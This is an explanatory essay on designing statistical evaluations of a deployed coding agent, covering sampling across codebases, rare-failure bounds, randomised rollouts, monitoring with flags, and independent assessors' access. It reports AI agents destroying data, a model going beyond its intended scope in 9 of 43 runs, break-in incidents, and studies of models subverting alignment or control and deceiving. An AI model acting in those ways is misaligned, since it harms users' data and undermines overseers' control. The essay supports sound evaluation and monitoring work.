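A company that deploys an agent in thousands of codebases can't run a randomised trial in each one first, so it has to test the agent in some settings and draw conclusions about the rest. It can easily miss the few settings where the agent does damage. Suppose a company's coding agent works in 2,000 customer codebases and asks for approval before every database command. The company wants to drop the approval step, but worries that the agent will then sometimes destroy data the customer wanted to keep.

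### The decision and the settings

The company should begin by listing its options. It could drop the approval step everywhere, keep it everywhere, or drop it only in some kinds of codebase. The third option requires measuring failure rates separately for kinds of codebase that the company can recognise in advance. Writing down which results would lead to which choice also helps, such as dropping the step wherever the failure rate is almost certainly below 1 in 1,000.

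Evaluators sometimes measure something other than what the decision depends on. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. One complained that people confuse users' current performance with AI and their likely performance after a few years of practice. Similarly, developers might write vaguer instructions once the approval step is removed and they no longer see each command, and a test that keeps the step can't measure that change.

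The company then needs a list of every setting the decision covers and a rule for weighting them. A customer with 30% of the tasks but only one codebase gets 30% of the weight if every task counts equally, and 0.05% if every codebase does. Weighting by task is right for predicting the number of incidents, and weighting by codebase for predicting how many customers will have a problem.

If the list of runs is incomplete, an evaluator can miss failures no matter how many runs they check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 runs but left out some with internet access, including one with a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the missing runs only while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs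 of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner.

Safeguards can miss a setting in the same way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap in bioweapon filtering of contractor chats lasted eleven months, until April 2026.

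A setting also includes details that evaluators rarely think to list. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) gave four models the same prompts on Windows and Linux. Several chose Microsoft's .NET tools on Windows, and Python or Node.js on Linux. In another test, of which cloud service agents prefer, the username happened to be "azureuser". The agent chose Azure, Microsoft's own service, and the testers couldn't tell whether the username had influenced it. Agents also skipped security features when a folder name suggested a throwaway prototype. Microsoft doesn't give the number of runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

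Microsoft advises fixing the test environment, using neutral names, and recording the operating system and the versions of the model, scaffold and tools with every result. This makes results easier to compare, but a company that runs every test on the same Linux machine can't tell whether the agent behaves differently for its Windows users. It should keep the environment the same within each comparison and vary it between settings.

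### Average, spread, worst group or share above a limit

The two agents that both succeeded 90% of the time, one evenly and one with a disastrous tenth codebase, look the same or very different depending on what the evaluator estimates:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation between codebases | 0 points | 24 points |
| Failure rate in the worst codebase | 10% | 82% |
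| Share of codebases with a failure rate above 20% | 0% | 10% |

These are true rates, which an evaluator never sees. The worst observed rate is usually too high because of regression to the mean. It is safer to name the important groups in advance and report an estimate and an upper limit for each.

For a company with thousands of customers, the most useful figure is often the share of codebases where the agent's failure rate exceeds a limit, but noise distorts this share. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 10% in every codebase and the company runs ten tasks in each. About 7% of the codebases will have three or more failures and so appear to exceed a limit of 20%.

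Counting partially pooled estimates instead tends to understate the share of codebases with low success rates. In the earlier example of 20 codebases, the true success rates had a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 16 points. If they follow a beta distribution, 6.3% of such codebases have a true success rate below 50%. With ten tasks each, counting raw scores would give 7.0% on average, while counting pooled estimates would give 3.5%. The evaluator should therefore calculate the share from the fitted distribution, though 20 codebases are too few to show whether its tail has the right shape. Bi and colleagues similarly warn that pooling tuned for average accuracy can hide errors in a small group.

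### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the company wants to know the average success rate across its codebases. It picks S codebases at random, gives the agent M tasks in each and runs every task N times. Adding codebases as a further level to the earlier formula for repeated runs gives the variance of the average:

V_S/S + V_T/(S × M) + V_R/(S × M × N).

V_S is the variance between codebases, V_T the variance between tasks in the same codebase, and V_R the run-to-run variance. More codebases shrink all three terms, but each new codebase is expensive because the company needs the owner's permission and a safe copy. If a codebase costs c_S, a task c_T and a run c_R, the most precise average for the money comes from

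M = √((c_S/c_T) × (V_T/V_S)) and N = √((c_T/c_R) × (V_R/V_T)).

Let the costs be $100, $10 and $1, and the variances 0.025, 0.085 and 0.05, which add up to the 0.16 expected for single runs with an 80% success rate. The formulas then give about six tasks per codebase and two runs per task. Here are four ways to spend $20,000:

| Codebases | Tasks in each | Runs per task | Standard error of the average | Reliability of one codebase's score | Chance of including a codebase from a 1% group |
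|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40 | 15 | 3.9 points | 0.92 | 17% |
| 37 | 40 | 1 | 2.8 points | 0.88 | 31% |
| 116 | 6 | 2 | 1.9 points | 0.58 | 69% |
| 180 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 points | 0.16 | 84% |

The design with 116 codebases gives the most precise average. But a company that has to make a separate decision for each codebase would do better with 37 codebases and 40 tasks in each, because six tasks per codebase are too few to judge any one of them. Running every task 15 times is a poor use of money here, because it halves the number of codebases and hardly makes each one's score more precise. Repeats are more useful when the company needs to know whether the agent succeeds every time.

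The company won't know the variances beforehand, but it can estimate them in a small pilot with at least two tasks per codebase and two runs per task. With only one run of one task in each codebase, it couldn't separate the three kinds of variance.

### Failures in a small part of usage

Suppose that without the approval step the agent destroys data in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and that all of these failures happen in the 1% of runs that involve an old type of database. The failure rate in those runs is 1 in 100. An evaluator who samples 3,000 runs at random from all usage has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9999^3000). Sampling 300 runs on the old database instead raises that chance to about 95% (1 − 0.99^300).

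By the rule of three, if n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is the failure rate p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the evaluator can therefore say that the overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. This limit is correct but ten times the true rate. The evaluator can say much less about the old database, because only about 30 of the runs would have used it, and 30 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

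The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the evaluator detects every failure. If an automatic judge catches only half the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

The same arithmetic applies to the number of settings. If 1% of codebases use the old database and nobody knows which, the evaluator needs a random sample of about 300 different codebases to be 95% sure of including one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With 30 codebases, the chance of including one is only 26%, even if the evaluator runs the agent thousands of times in each.

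Testing an affected codebase doesn't guarantee seeing a failure in it. Testing 300 codebases with 300 runs in each takes 90,000 runs and has a 94% chance of showing at least one failure. Spreading the runs out is more efficient. If the company runs the agent 15 times in each of its 2,000 codebases, 300 of the 30,000 runs will be in the 20 affected codebases, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

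However, the 30,000 runs would produce only about three failures, perhaps each in a different codebase. The evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent fails occasionally in every codebase or often in a few. The next step is to run the agent another 300 times in each codebase where it failed. If the failure rate in a codebase is 1 in 100, about three more failures should appear there, whereas at 1 in 10,000 there is a 97% chance of none.

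Evaluators can save most of this effort by oversampling settings that look risky. Suppose the company knows which codebases use old databases and takes 300 of its 3,000 runs from them. Three of the 300 runs fail and none of the others do. The raw failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which is too high because runs on these codebases make up 10% of the sample but only 1% of usage. Weighting each group by its share of usage gives 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0%, or 1 in 10,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other codebases, where the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 900 after 2,700 clean runs.

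A targeted test can be small if failures are common in the setting. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. At that failure rate, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 13 runs. But to oversample risky settings, the evaluator has to guess which ones they are. Past incidents and blocked commands are a good basis for guessing, and the evaluator should keep some runs for a random sample in case the guesses are wrong.

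### Randomising what can be randomised

The company can randomise which codebases keep the approval step, though not which ones have old databases. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed advice on such trials. Its 33 guidelines are meant for trials of how access to AI affects people, but much of the advice also applies to comparing permission rules or versions of an agent.

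They recommend randomising units that don't affect each other. If two developers share a database and only one has the approval step, the other's agent can still destroy both developers' data. The company should therefore randomise whole codebases. This makes the estimate less precise, because it multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of tasks per codebase. With ten tasks per codebase and the ICC of 0.17 from the earlier example, the variance is about 2.5 times what it would be if the company randomised individual tasks.

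Kelly and colleagues also recommend stratified randomisation, which means dividing the units into groups and then randomising within each group. Suppose six codebases in the trial have old databases. If a coin toss assigns each one to a side of the trial, there is a 22% chance that at least five will land on the same side, leaving almost no comparison. Stratified randomisation avoids this by randomly assigning three to each side.

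If the company has already decided to drop the approval step everywhere, it can still randomise the order in which codebases switch. For example, it could divide 60 codebases into six groups and switch one randomly chosen group each week. In every week except the last, it can compare codebases that have switched with those that haven't. Experts suggested phased rollouts like this to Paskov and colleagues, among other solutions.

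To compare groups, Kelly and colleagues follow the usual rules for subgroup analysis, which include planning the groups in advance, testing for interactions and using a sample about four times as large. For new claims, they also set a stricter p-value threshold of 0.005, which requires about 70% more data than the usual 0.05.

Few trials come close to these sizes. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly between two conditions and two kinds of user, can reliably detect a difference in effect between the two kinds of user only if that difference exceeds one standard deviation, even at the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.005, detecting an overall effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 330 participants, and detecting a difference in effect of that size takes about 1,330.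 Only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000 participants.

A threshold this strict would hide most early signs of harm, but Kelly and colleagues also ask researchers to report all harms by group, significant or not. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

### Applying the results to a different mix of users

Suppose the agent fails on 4% of tasks from experienced users and 10% of tasks from beginners. The test included 800 tasks from experienced users and 200 from beginners, so the overall failure rate was 5.2%. A new customer expects 70% of its tasks to come from beginners. Its predicted failure rate is

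0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.2%.

To reweight, the evaluator multiplies each group's rate by its share in the new mix and adds the results. The same method works for treatment effects.

Reweighting loses precision, because the prediction depends mostly on the 200 tasks from beginners. Each task gets a weight w equal to its group's share of the new mix divided by the group's share of the test, which is 3.5 for beginners and 0.375 for experienced users. The effective number of tasks is (Σw)²/Σw², or about 390 instead of 1,000.

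Reweighting can't correct for a group that the test left out. If no beginners took part, no weighting of the other users' results will give the beginners' failure rate. Evaluators sometimes assume that the missing group resembles one they tested, but they should label this as a guess.

Reweighting can also fail when customers differ in how characteristics combine. Suppose two customers each have half of their tasks submitted by beginners and half of their tasks in Rust. At one customer, beginners submit all of the Rust tasks, and at the other they submit none of them. If the agent fails mainly when beginners use Rust, the two customers will have very different failure rates, but an evaluator who matches the share of beginners and the share of Rust separately will predict the same rate for both.

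Some differences won't be in the records. For instance, the new customer's beginners might have no experienced colleagues to check the agent's work. The company can look for such problems by leaving out a few existing customers, predicting their failure rates from the other customers' rates, and comparing the predictions with the actual rates. If the errors are larger than chance would produce, predictions for new customers need a wider margin of error.

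### Updates and opt-outs

An agent can change during a study. Microsoft warns that agents, code editors and their extensions update themselves, sometimes without a visible sign, so scores can shift within days for no apparent reason. The usual remedy, also found in the guidelines and the expert interviews, is to use a fixed version of the model throughout.

Where a provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the company should at least test both options during the same weeks, so that an update affects both. It can also rerun a fixed set of tasks every week to detect changes, but with 100 tasks and the run-to-run variance of 0.05 used above, comparing two weeks reliably detects only changes of about 9 percentage points or more.

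If a study tests a fixed version of the agent, customers may no longer use that version by the time the study ends. One compromise is to repeat a smaller test after each major update, focusing on the settings where the previous version did worst.

Users may also refuse the option they were assigned. Suppose the company drops the approval step in half of the codebases, but a quarter of those customers switch it back on. They probably have the most fragile databases, so leaving them out would make the change look safer than it is. Kelly and colleagues recommend an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by the option they were assigned. If failures rise by 3 per 1,000 tasks across all codebases assigned to the change, the rise among the 75% that accepted it is 3/0.75, or 4 per 1,000. This assumes that each codebase has the same number of tasks and that the change had no effect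 on customers who switched the step back on.

Some users refuse to let anyone study their records. If they account for 10% of tasks and the agent fails on 2% of the tasks the company can see, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. The extremes are unlikely, but the refusals probably aren't random. If banks refuse more often than hobbyists, the company will know least about the customers for whom a failure does the most harm. It can learn some of what it's missing by testing the agent on artificial codebases that resemble theirs.

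### Privacy

Results by setting are harder to keep anonymous than an overall average. A failure rate for "COBOL codebases" identifies the customer if only one customer has them. Evaluators often hide any group with fewer than, say, 20 users, but a rare failure may occur only in such a group. Adding random noise to the published counts protects people better, but it can easily obscure a count as small as three failures.

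Evaluators can also send the checking program to each customer, who runs it on their own records and returns only the number of tasks and the number of failures. These counts are enough to calculate the variance between settings, the pooled estimates and the share of codebases with a failure rate above a limit. Finding out why the agent failed usually still requires someone to read the records. Kelly and colleagues recommend asking for consent to each use of the data separately, so a customer could agree to share counts and decide after an incident whether to share full records.

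### Confirming the results and monitoring

Suppose the trial suggests that removing the approval step is dangerous with old databases and safe everywhere else. The company should test both claims in codebases outside the trial, using the credibility criteria for subgroup findings. Testing the claim of safety requires many codebases. Even if none of 60 new codebases without old databases exceeds the failure limit, up to 5% of such codebases could still exceed it, by the rule of three.

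After the change, the company will probably rely on an automatic monitor to check the agent's work. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In a month with a million runs and 100 failures, it would flag about 10,100 runs, of which only 90 would be real failures. Reviewers who read flagged runs at random would find fewer than one failure per hundred and might well stop paying attention.

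Counting the flags by setting makes them much more informative:

| | Runs | Failures | Flags | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old databases | 10,000 | 100 | 189 | 1.9% |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 0 | 9,900 | 1.0% |

If the flags on old databases were all false alarms, there would be about 100 of them, give or take 10. The actual number is too far above that to be due to chance. Nearly half of the flags are real failures, so a reviewer who reads 50 of them will find about 24 real failures.

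A group may also have a high share of flags because the monitor gives more false alarms on unusual work. Reviewers need to read some flagged runs from each group before anyone blames the agent. They should also read a random sample of runs without flags, because otherwise the company can't learn what the monitor misses. The company will check the results repeatedly, so it should use the methods that remain valid when it does.

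### What laboratories and outside assessors publish

AI companies already monitor some of their own agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automatic review of the company's internal model use after it happens, and controls that block some actions. It assesses context-dependent misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that appear only in certain situations, separately from misalignment that is present everywhere. Anthropic lists as a limitation that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

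In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this analysis in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

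The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Reviewers in this position can judge a company's argument, but they can't pick settings themselves and check whether the agent behaves badly in one of them despite an acceptable average.

Outside assessors have since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

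OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with a pilot involving four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them during training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use. The study could show whether this behaviour differs between the three settings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

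It is unclear how much these assessors can establish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding. Apollo secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so readers should at least find out what it couldn't examine.

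Evaluators with good access may still be unable to publish their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

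No major AI company appears to publish how often its deployed agents take harmful actions for different kinds of user, codebase or task. The closest figures are Anthropic's for Claude Code, which break down success and interruptions by users' experience but don't cover harm. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep customers' records private, but they could publish a table of broad kinds of use without exposing any customer. For each kind, the table could give the number of runs monitored, the number of confirmed failures and the share of failures that the monitor catches in tests. Outsiders could then calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for every kind of use, even those with no confirmed failures.
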